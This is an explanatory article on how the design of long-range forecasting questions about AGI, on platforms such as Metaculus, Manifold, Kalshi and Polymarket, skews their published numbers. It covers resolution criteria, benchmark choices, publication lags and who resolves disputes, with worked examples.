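# Structural biases in long-horizon forecasting questions about AI milestones

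## What a long-range forecast of an AI milestone reports

A long-range forecast of an AI milestone is a published date or probability for an event in the development of artificial intelligence, usually years away. Most of this forecasting concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person can. The forecasts come from websites where volunteers post estimates, markets where traders bet on outcomes, and surveys of experts. News articles quote them often. *Less Noise, More Truth*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, lists the site's question on the arrival of AGI among its most-cited.

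Forecasters answer a question with fixed wording. The question's resolution criteria are the written conditions under which somebody will declare it answered, and with which answer. These criteria may not match the milestone the reader cares about, so a good forecast of the question's answer can still be a poor guide to the milestone.

### Where the numbers come from

Metaculus users give a probability for a yes-or-no question, or spread probability over a range of dates for a "when" question. The site publishes a Community Prediction, which Metaculus describes as the median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. In Metaculus's example, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the published number falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. Users stake no money but compete for leaderboard places, medals and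 some cash prizes.

Manifold is a market site that uses play money called mana, which it gives to new users. Its market *AGI When?* has one outcome for each year, and traders buy shares in the years they think likely. The headline is an "expected" year, the mean of the listed years weighted by their probabilities, and a few very late dates can pull it well past the median. One trader was puzzled that the years 2025 to 2029 together held 62% of the probability while the headline was 2031, but both figures were correct. The mean is also capped, because traders treat the last year on the list as "that year or later".

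Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets where people trade YES and NO contracts for real money. A YES contract pays $1 if the criteria are met and nothing otherwise, and a NO contract pays the reverse. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates Kalshi as an exchange, while Polymarket's international platform runs on a blockchain. Early in 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that monthly volume on such markets had grown from millions to billions of dollars, though sport made up 81% of Kalshi's volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and AI milestones made up only a small share.

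Expert panels and tournaments put the same questions to a chosen group. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record at predicting world events. The institute reports each group's median. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to Rose Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages over four months, with rewards meant to encourage persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts.

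*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but these systems still have to forecast whatever a question's resolution criteria count.

### Why people read a price as a probability

Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 40% chance. She expects the contract to pay 40 cents on average, so she buys. Others who agree with her also buy, which raises the price, while traders who think the chance is 20% sell, which lowers it. When buying and selling balance, the price looks like a pooled estimate of the probability.

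The percentage a prediction market displays differs from the prices at which people can trade. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed 66% for one range of values, with YES priced at 68.3 cents and NO at 37.3 cents. Buying NO at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling YES at 62.7 cents. The midpoint of 62.7 and 68.3 is 65.5, which the page rounds up to 66%. Someone who believed the probability was 64% would have expected to lose money buying either YES or NO.

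Whether the balancing price really equals what traders believe on average is a question economists have argued over. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out a case in which it does. Their traders are cautious in a particular way (they have logarithmic utility, so each further dollar matters less to them the richer they are). A trader with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *q*, facing a price *π*, then wants to buy

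x = y (q − π) / (π (1 − π))

contracts, and a negative answer means selling. Take three traders with $100 each who believe 20%, 30% and 70%. At a price of 40 cents, their average belief, the first wants to sell about 83 contracts, the second to sell about 42 and the third to buy 125. Supply meets demand. If the optimist has $300 instead, the balancing price rises to 52 cents, since the price is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth.

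Wolfers and Zitzewitz were replying to the economist Charles Manski, who had asked what logical basis there was for reading prices this way. In Manski's model, traders do not mind risk and bet everything they have. If they are all equally rich, and a third of them think the event has a 40% chance while the rest think it has a 5% chance, the market settles at 33 cents, although the average belief is only 17%. At that price a buyer gets twice as many contracts for his money as a seller does, so the third who buy balance the two-thirds who sell.

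Few people bet like that. For bettors with ordinary levels of caution, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found gaps of about a percentage point when beliefs were moderately spread out. The gaps widened as beliefs spread further, and were largest for prices near zero or one. They may therefore be larger for AGI contracts, because informed people's forecasts differ by decades and a contract with a near deadline may trade at a few cents.

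*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket for calibration, which means that contracts trading at 70 cents should pay out about 70% of the time. On average, Kalshi prices were close to calibrated near settlement but bunched towards 50% further out. Le measures this bunching with a slope, where 1 means calibrated and anything higher means that prices are too close to 50%. Averaged over the kinds of Kalshi contract studied, the slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 for trades more than a month before closing. Taken alone, a slope of 1.32 implies that a contract priced at 20 cents has roughly a 14% chance of paying out.

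That correction can't be applied directly to AI contracts. Le's categories are sports, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment, which differ a lot from one another. Technology launches on Polymarket fell into a leftover group that he did not analyse separately. His longest time range also starts at one month, while a contract on AGI may have years to run.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the usual way to compare how well different sources forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

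Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, and 70% and 20% to two events that don't. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. This is somewhat better than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Nearly all of the error comes from the 70% forecast.

The Brier score is "proper", meaning a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the probability she believes. Metaculus rewards its users with a different proper rule, based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, according to its *Scores FAQ*. It also reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021, about what a forecaster would get by putting 67% on the correct answer every time. That figure covers only questions that had resolved by then, which leaves out almost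 all questions about AGI.

### Structural bias

Forecasts also contain ordinary errors of belief, which better information or calmer judgment would reduce. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much less than happened. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

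Structural bias is a gap, caused by a question's design, between the published number and what forecasters believe about the milestone. The gap would remain even if every forecaster were informed and sincere.

A hypothetical contract pays $1 if a certain company announces AGI before 2030. All traders correctly estimate a 60% chance that the company will build AGI by then, an 80% chance that it will announce this in time if it does, and a 5% chance that it will announce AGI anyway if it does not. The fair price is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50 cents. A newspaper that reports this price as "a 50% chance of AGI" understates the company's chance of building AGI by ten points.

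Better forecasters, whether people or Alexander's AI systems, cannot close a gap like this one. Only a different question or a correction by the reader can. In practice, both kinds of error affect the same number and can cancel, so a roughly correct forecast is weak evidence that the question was sound.

### Three dates for AGI

In 2026 a reader looking for the expected arrival of AGI could have found these:

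| Source | Date of the forecast | Published year | What the number is | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Summer 2026 | 2030 (8 November) | Median of about 1,900 forecasters | Somebody devises, tests and publicly announces a "general AI system" |
| Manifold | May 2026 | 2046 | Mean over the listed years | An AI can pass a demanding Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person |
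| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 | Median, assuming it happens before 2100 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists |

The first two are sixteen years apart, and the first and last are twenty years apart. Some of the difference comes from real disagreement between different groups of people, but a good part of it has other causes.

The LEAP figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its bar is high: a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The year 2050 is also the answer to only half of a two-part question. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the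 dates assume that this happens. For an overall chance of one half, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional median was 2050 and their 75% point was 2065, so that falls around 2057. (This treats the two medians as one person's views, which is a rough approximation.)

The panellists were forecasting what their own panel would later conclude, which is not quite the same as forecasting AGI. This sort of framing is easy to misreport. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its report after an error on this point in another question.

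Metaculus offers a cleaner test of how much wording matters, because it asks the same community two AGI questions. In summer 2026 the median date for the first "weakly general" AI system was 3 September 2027, more than three years before the median for a "general" one. The gap comes from the word "weakly" rather than from a difference in community or platform.

The date a forecast was made also matters. Around 20 June 2026, the Metaculus median for "weakly general" AI was 23 June 2028. By late July, the median had moved more than nine months earlier.

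Some published comparisons pair forecasts that are hardly comparable. Around the end of 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, and then that Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036. The first forecast is about a company's statement and the second is about a technical event, so either could be right regardless of the other.

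### Why AI milestones are hard cases

Forecasting sites do well with elections and economic statistics, where the date is near and an official body publishes the result. AI milestones mostly lack these advantages.

Metaculus warns its question writers that good questions get harder to write the further ahead they look, because the criteria have to cover every way the world might turn out. In prediction markets, a long horizon also ties up traders' money until the contract settles. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes how traders with better uses for their cash stay away from such markets, causing prices to drift from beliefs. Kalshi and Polymarket have begun to pay interest on open positions.

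People also disagree about what the milestone is. No official body certifies general intelligence, so a question writer has to pick a stand-in such as a set of tests, a panel's opinion or a company's announcement.

A test that nearly every strong model passes no longer separates them, and a question that relies on it may resolve YES long before the milestone its author had in mind. In summer 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, to reach 96.5% before 2027. Forecasters also have trouble keeping up with progress. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the groups' median forecasts were that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours. Before the survey closed, METR, which measures this, reported a model at three hours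 and six minutes.

The Metaculus questions require a public announcement, and the LEAP definition requires a commercially available system. If a company built AGI and kept it for internal use, it would not count under either, so the forecasts are more about when AGI will be disclosed than when it will be built.

For all these reasons a forecast of this kind needs checking before use, and the order matters, since there is little point in adjusting a price for interest if the contract pays on the wrong event:

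1. Compare the resolution criteria with the milestone.
2. Find out who decides the outcome, and how freely.
3. Look for people who gain from one answer and can influence it.
4. Ask what happens if the question closes without a yes or a no.
5. For a market price, correct for the time that money stays locked up.
6. Consider what forecasters stake: money, play money or points.
7. See whether the forecast depends on some other event happening first.
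8. Judge the source's track record on questions as long as this one.

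## Comparing the resolution criteria with the milestone

The date that news stories give for "weak AGI" usually comes from Metaculus question 3479, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It opened in January 2020, and about 1,800 people had forecast on it by summer 2026. Someone who sees only the headline probably imagines a program that can do most of what an educated person does at a desk.

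The criteria are narrower and odder than that. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces them in full. One software system has to manage four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, the text-only award in a yearly contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
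- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified", so it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe what it sees while it plays. This clause stops a developer from combining four specialist programs and calling the result general.

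### What AI has passed so far

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, suggested that the Atari game was the only criterion left to meet. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT. This is a fair rough account of what AI can do, but a much less accurate reading of the criteria.

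The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, before the question opened, and nobody ever won the silver prize. The best-known evidence for GPT-4.5 is a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program and picked GPT-4.5, playing a character, as the human 73% of the time. Somebody would have to decide whether a five-minute conversation counts as a test "of the type" the Loebner judges ran. Researchers also don't repeat the experiment for each new model. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence. For Turing's original game, it lists only evidence from earlier GPT models.

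GPT-3 came close to passing on the Winograd puzzles but did not. It scored just under 90% on the original set and 78% at best on Winogrande, the harder set that the question gives as an example, according to OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande in 2023. Today's far stronger models would very probably clear 90%, but leading developers have mostly stopped reporting the score, so someone may have to run the test to resolve the question.

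GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT mathematics section, above the roughly 600 that the question requires. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is harder to meet. Developers train their models on enormous collections of web text, which contain many old SAT papers, and they seldom publish what the training data includes. Read literally, the limit may rule out every leading model, and outsiders cannot check whether a model meets it.

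Montezuma's Revenge was a deliberately hard choice. Points come rarely, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no feedback on what it is doing right. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. A specialised program called Go-Explore had mastered the game by 2021, but it used billions of frames.

General models had a different problem, at least in 2025. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on seven Atari games of this kind. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model correctly identified the key as its next goal but consistently failed to reach it. *AtariBench* (2026) covers 20 Atari games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best overall. But each model gets only ten 30-second runs, or five minutes of play, per game. That is enough to rank models but far too little to show whether one could learn a game over 100 hours.

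The unity clause has also become harder to apply since 2020. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model's results on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. In one setup, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote parsers, planners and search programs for each game, and sometimes small software libraries. If a model wrote and trained its own Montezuma player in this way, it is unclear whether that would count as one unified system.

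Defenders of the question can reasonably answer complaints that these are odd tests by arguing that a single system that does four such different things, without special training for each, could almost certainly do many others. Passing would therefore be good evidence of generality, but a system can be very general without anyone having tested it on Montezuma's Revenge.

### How the forecast moved

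Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reported that in July 2023 the median for question 3479 was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. The later figures are those Metaculus displayed at the time.

| When | Median date | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 30 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 22 |
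| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | 25 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 |
| Late July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 13 |

Although AI improved enormously between July 2023 and June 2026, the median forecast date ended up 29 months later. For most of the final year, it stayed about two years away. In July 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve before 28 December 2025, but it did not.

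Some of this may be ordinary error, since the 2023 forecasters could have been too optimistic. The mix of people forecasting also changes. But much of it looks like the result of forecasters learning what the criteria require. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. One trader in that market bet on NO, citing the Montezuma and "unified system" requirements.

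The question was still unresolved in late July 2026. By 10 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI had also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. The forecast of around September 2027 was a prediction of when somebody would demonstrate a particular combination of abilities, or say with authority that a system had them. As a prediction of when AI will manage school mathematics and a 1984 video game, it would be absurd given these developments.

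### The stricter question

Metaculus question 5121 omits the word "weakly" and has stricter criteria. Its Turing test lasts two hours, participants can send images and audio, and the judges are instructed to unmask the machine with difficult questions. The system must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions when given a suitable robot body. The other two criteria are high scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and on APPS, a set of programming problems.

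These four are in very different states. OpenAI's o1 had passed 90% on MMLU by the end of 2024, while leading developers seldom report APPS scores. Robotics has further to go. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave several language models control of robot bodies ranging from simulated toys to a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot, but controlling these is still a long way from building a detailed kit.

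The wording of Metaculus question 5121 has changed. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question, requires a 90% average on MMLU and at least 75% in every subject. By February 2026 the Metaculus text no longer included the second condition, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*. Dropping it was sensible, because the answer keys for some MMLU subjects contain many errors, so a perfect system could score below 75% in those subjects. But old and new forecasts in the same chart now answer slightly different questions, and anyone comparing Manifold with Metaculus may be comparing forecasts made under different criteria.

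The median for question 5121 moved only four months, from June 2033 to February 2033, between October 2025 and June 2026. Metaculus forecasters then brought it forward to November 2030 in about five weeks. Question 5121, the "general" question, has no Montezuma requirement and no limit on SAT exams, so it could in principle resolve before the "weakly general" one.

### Working back to the milestone

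Write M for the milestone the reader cares about and "yes" for the event that the question resolves yes by some date. Then

P(yes) = P(M) · P(yes | M) + P(not M) · P(yes | not M)

The term P(yes | M) is the chance that the question resolves yes if the milestone really happens, and P(yes | not M) is the chance that it resolves yes anyway. Call them *a* and *b*. For a sound question *a* is near 1 and *b* is near 0, and the published number is then close to P(M). Someone who has the published number and wants P(M) can turn the formula round:

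P(M) = (P(yes) − b) / (a − b)

In late July 2026, forecasters gave question 3479 an even chance of resolving yes by 3 September 2027. Suppose the milestone, M, is an AI that can do most of an ordinary office worker's tasks by that date. A reader who finds the criteria too strict might think that if such an AI exists, there is only a 55% chance that somebody will have shown it passing all four tests, and that if it doesn't, there is a 5% chance that the question resolves yes anyway. For this reader, P(M) is (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.55 − 0.05), or 90%.

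Another reader might expect Metaculus to resolve the question generously, based on a developer's claim, and put *a* at 90% and *b* at 30%. P(M) is then 0.20 / 0.60, or 33%. Both readers accept the published forecast of 50%, but their probabilities for the milestone differ by 57 points because they read the criteria differently.

The denominator also gives a warning. If *a* is 55% and *b* is 45%, an error of one point in the published number becomes an error of ten points in P(M). A question like that says almost nothing about the milestone, however good its forecasters are. (If the formula gives a probability below 0 or above 1, the reader's *a* and *b* are inconsistent with the forecast, and one of the three numbers has to give.)

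Estimates of the mismatch sometimes already exist, but they usually reverse the conditional probability. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* was a market on whether question 5121 will resolve on a system that the market's author would not call AGI, and it stood at 76%. That is the chance of "not M" given a yes, not *b*. If question 5121 has a 50% chance of resolving by November 2030, then the chance that it resolves on real AGI by then is 0.50 × 0.24, or 12%. AGI could also arrive by then without the question resolving, for instance because nobody builds the car, so P(M) lies between 12% and 62%. The market had only seven traders, so the 76% is little more than an illustration, but it shows how much doubt about the criteria widens the range.

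### Strict, loose, lapsed and late

The Montezuma clause and SAT limit in question 3479 are too strict, which lowers *a*. Question 5121 is also too strict, with the same effect on *a*, for a reader who cares mainly about office work, because a system that automated all of that work but could not use a screwdriver would not count.

A lapsed test has the same effect more slowly. A contest can stop, as the Loebner Prize did, or developers can lose interest in a benchmark that every strong model passes. The ability then exists, but nobody is measuring it with that test. In bad cases the question is never resolved and has to be voided.

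Loose criteria raise *b*. For example, the Metaculus question about a score of 85% on ARC, the set of visual puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-2, resolved in December 2024 after OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5%. But o3 did not win the prize that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had offered for 85%. To win, an entry had to reach that score on a private set of puzzles, in a competition with tight computing limits and no internet access, and its makers had to publish their code. The 87.5% came from a different, semi-private set, and o3 used about 172 times as much computing power as in the run that kept to ARC Prize's $10,000 limit, where it scored 75.7%.

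Both outcomes were correct under their own rules, but probably neither was the milestone the reader had in mind. Someone who had taken 85% on ARC as a sign of human-like general reasoning would have had to conclude that such reasoning had arrived in 2024, but François Chollet, who created the test, said at the time that he did not think o3 was AGI. ARC Prize later published harder versions, and wrote in its account of Astra that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI either.

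On the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, a model's score can depend heavily on the software setup, which a question writer might not specify. With ARC Prize's standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored at most 62.7%. With a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9%. A question about "85% on ARC-AGI-3" would have resolved no with the first setup and yes with the second. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) avoided this problem by using the winners that ARC Prize announced and naming the relevant leaderboard column. However, it asked about a competition whose rules excluded the strongest commercial models.

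The remaining mismatch arises because Question 3479 uses the date when the winning system and its capabilities are first described publicly, in a talk, paper or press release. The internal model behind OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes solution was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so a gap between building a system and describing it is quite ordinary.

Its effect depends heavily on the deadline. Suppose a laboratory has a steady 2% chance each month of building the system, and always waits nine months before describing it. These are the chances of building it, and of having described it, by each deadline:

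| Deadline | Built by then | Described by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22% | 6% |
| 2 years | 38% | 26% |
| 5 years | 70% | 64% |

So a nine-month lag cuts a one-year forecast by almost three-quarters and a five-year forecast by less than a tenth. The lag matters a good deal for judging what laboratories can do now, but little over five years.

The dating rule also allows a question to resolve to a date that has already passed. Judges may decide in 2028 that a system from 2026 met the criteria, and the question would then resolve to 2026. Forecasters who suspect that an existing system qualifies can therefore sensibly put some probability on past dates.

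### One olympiad, several answers

In July 2025 two AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, the gold threshold that year, and the olympiad's coordinators marked its work. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model, whose work was marked by three former medallists.

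The comparison was simple in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that grades public predictions. It counts the forecast of an AI gold medal as correct because Gemini scored 35 points.

A better-known forecast had more conditions. Some years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could become dangerous very suddenly, had given the same event more than a 16% chance, while Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, had given it less than 8%. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces their terms, which require an AI built before the contest and working under the time controls "etc." of the IMO Grand Challenge.

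That "etc." stands for important requirements beyond the time controls. The Grand Challenge, which computer scientists proposed in 2019, also required the AI to write proofs in a formal language that a computer could check, and required its makers to release it as open-source software before the contest began. Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model both wrote ordinary prose, and neither was open source. Neither would count under the full rules, though both had a strong case under the time controls alone.

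Manifold's market avoids the argument by resolving YES if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. Its managers still had to correct the qualifying years to 2023–2025, after Christiano pointed out a mistake, and change "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025".

The choice of rules also affects which outlook the result supports, and how strongly. A yes was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's numbers as on Christiano's, so it favors Yudkowsky's outlook by at least two to one. A no is only about 1.1 times as likely on Christiano's numbers (0.92 / 0.84), so it favors his very slightly. Requiring open-source code would have turned fairly strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view into weak evidence for Christiano's, although the machines did the same mathematics.

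### Is precision worth a loose fit?

Question writers usually reply that a precise question slightly off the milestone is better than a vague one that matches it, because nobody can score the vague one.

The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with how the report graded its ten predictions from the previous year. It counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and required a prediction with several conditions to satisfy all of them. Without any conditions for AGI, it is hard to see how the "AGI 2027" prediction could be graded the same way.

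Vague wording causes trouble even for careful people judging their own predictions. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs, she decided that the prediction had plainly failed, but when she checked, she found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed.

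Vague criteria can also keep people from forecasting. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 left the outcome to agreement among "industry experts", and one commenter declined to bet, saying such experts are biased.

But question 3479 is a problem for this reply. After six and a half years, people were still arguing about which of its tests AI had passed. Its criteria include percentages and a count of rooms, but much of their precision depends on vague phrases like "of the type" and "robust version". The numbers give readers more confidence in the criteria than they should have.

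Alexander complains that forecasting sites keep trying to "screw you over" through their resolution criteria. Forecasters who compete for points or money study the exact wording of a question because it determines their reward. The further that wording departs from the milestone, the more effort they spend on technicalities, and the less their knowledge of AI affects the published forecast.

Under the formula, precision is worth the trade if the reader can estimate *a* and *b* and they are far apart. A precise question with *a* at 80% and *b* at 10% is much more useful than a perfect definition that nobody can apply. When *a* and *b* are close together, a good score on the question is evidence that the forecasters understood the technicalities, but little evidence about whether they understood AI.

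### What a question writer can do

The easiest improvement is to publish each criterion as its own question. If Metaculus had split 3479 into four, readers could have seen the forecast for Montezuma's Revenge separately, and the median's move from 2026 to 2028 would have been much easier to understand. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) already asks a related question, with a limit of 30 minutes' play. In May 2025 its median was 29 January 2026, more than a year earlier than the median for 3479 that July, although its time limit is much stricter. Perhaps combining the criteria made the median for 3479 later than the game alone did, but only 61 people had forecast on the narrower question.

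A question writer who needs a single headline number can require most of the criteria instead of all of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and treated success on at least eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. Suppose a truly general system has a 90% chance of demonstrating each task, independently. It would demonstrate all ten 35% of the time, but eight or more 93% of the time. A system that is not general, with a 50% chance on each task, would demonstrate eight or more about 5% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller because the tasks are not independent. A developer who demonstrates one will probably demonstrate others.

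Question writers can also state a question's purpose and what the resolver should do if the literal criteria conflict with it. For question 3479, one sentence would have been enough, such as "the aim is to date a system with broad, ordinary human abilities, and a technical failure on one test should not delay resolution if the system can plainly do the task." This raises *a*, but it also gives the resolver more discretion, so forecasters will want to know who the resolver is.

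If a test may be discontinued, the question needs a named replacement, chosen before anyone knows which answer it would favour. A question on an ARC puzzle set could specify the version, the test setup and the spending limit, with a rule that if ARC Prize stops reporting scores for that version, the next one applies with a particular threshold. Picking that threshold is hard because the next version may not exist yet, but a small panel can choose it later, under a rule that it should be about as hard for people to reach as the old one.

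Finally, a writer can arrange for the test to happen. Question 3479 mainly lacks someone willing to test a current model on the Winogrande set, a few unpublished SAT-style papers and an Atari emulator. A promise to run the tests on the best available model every January would raise *a* more than any careful wording. The writer could also record two dates for each pass, when the system first existed and when the public learned of it, so that readers can see the publication lag.

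## Finding out who decides the outcome and with how much discretion

The resolver is whoever declares the outcome of a question. The choice of resolver hardly matters for an election, because any honest resolver will read the same official count. For an AI milestone, the resolver has to make judgments, such as whether a five-minute chat is a proper Turing test, and two competent people can decide differently. Forecasters know this, so their forecasts include a guess about how the resolver will decide.

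### Who decides on each platform

Metaculus staff normally declare the result, but a question can name other judges. Question 5121, the stricter AGI question, resolves on whichever of three events happens first. According to Manifold's copy of the question, these are a direct demonstration that one system meets all the criteria, a "confident credible statement" from its developers that it can, and a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. Staff also judge whether a Turing test was well designed. Readers can easily overlook the developers' statement, which would let a company settle the question with a credible press release, without showing its system assembling the required model Ferrari. The question doesn't name the two experts, so forecasters have to guess the opinions of people the author may not have chosen yet.

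On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually resolves it too, and may bet on it. Moderators step in if that person makes an unjustified decision or disappears.

A Kalshi staff member decides whether events meet the written rules, according to Astral Codex Ten. These decisions can be very literal. One market on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience was due to settle when a major news source published a figure. The New York Times published a preliminary number within minutes of the ceremony and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the preliminary number, so traders who had forecast the audience correctly lost.

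Polymarket's international platform uses UMA, an automated system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputes. Polymarket describes the usual procedure:

1. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
3. A challenge leads to a new proposal and another chance to challenge.
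4. A second challenge opens a debate of 24 to 48 hours, and then the token holders vote, which takes about two more days.

In August 2025, The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reported a new version of the oracle in which only approved accounts can propose outcomes, though anyone can still dispute them. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a newer contract that allows the bond size and the length of the challenge window to vary within set limits.

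A Polymarket spokeswoman said only 0.2% of contracts reach a vote, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. But a proposal that nobody challenges can still be wrong. PolymarketGuide's *How Do Markets Resolve?* warns that nobody can challenge a proposal once it has gone through, and PolymarketGuide's *The Market Resolution Process*, which looks back at a baseball market that resolved wrongly, notes that the system relies on somebody being available to dispute a mistake.

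Voters who end up on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each of them has a reason to guess how the others will vote. Usually the obvious guess is the true answer. Polymarket staff can also publish an opinion, which voters almost always follow, according to Astral Codex Ten. (Some voters also hold bets on the outcome, as Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports.)

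Challengers also have to consider how the voters will decide. If a proposer wins the vote, Polymarket returns the proposer's bond and adds half of the challenger's. Assuming a successful challenger gets the same terms, she would win $375 or lose $750. Unless she also has a bet on the outcome, she can expect to profit only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the voters will agree with her, however sure she is of the facts.

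### When the resolver disappears

Manifold user RemNi created a long series of markets, one for each year, with titles like "Will we get AGI before 2026?" All of them describe AGI as a system that can apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, "much like a human being", and can learn quickly and from experience. Each market resolves YES if somebody creates and publicly announces such a system before the deadline.

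Early on, a trader asked how RemNi would resolve Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* RemNi replied in the comments that no existing set of criteria seemed quite right, that the plan was to stay close to the general consensus, and that a list of criteria would follow. The list never appeared in the description, and RemNi later deleted the account, even though people had bet partly on RemNi's judgement.

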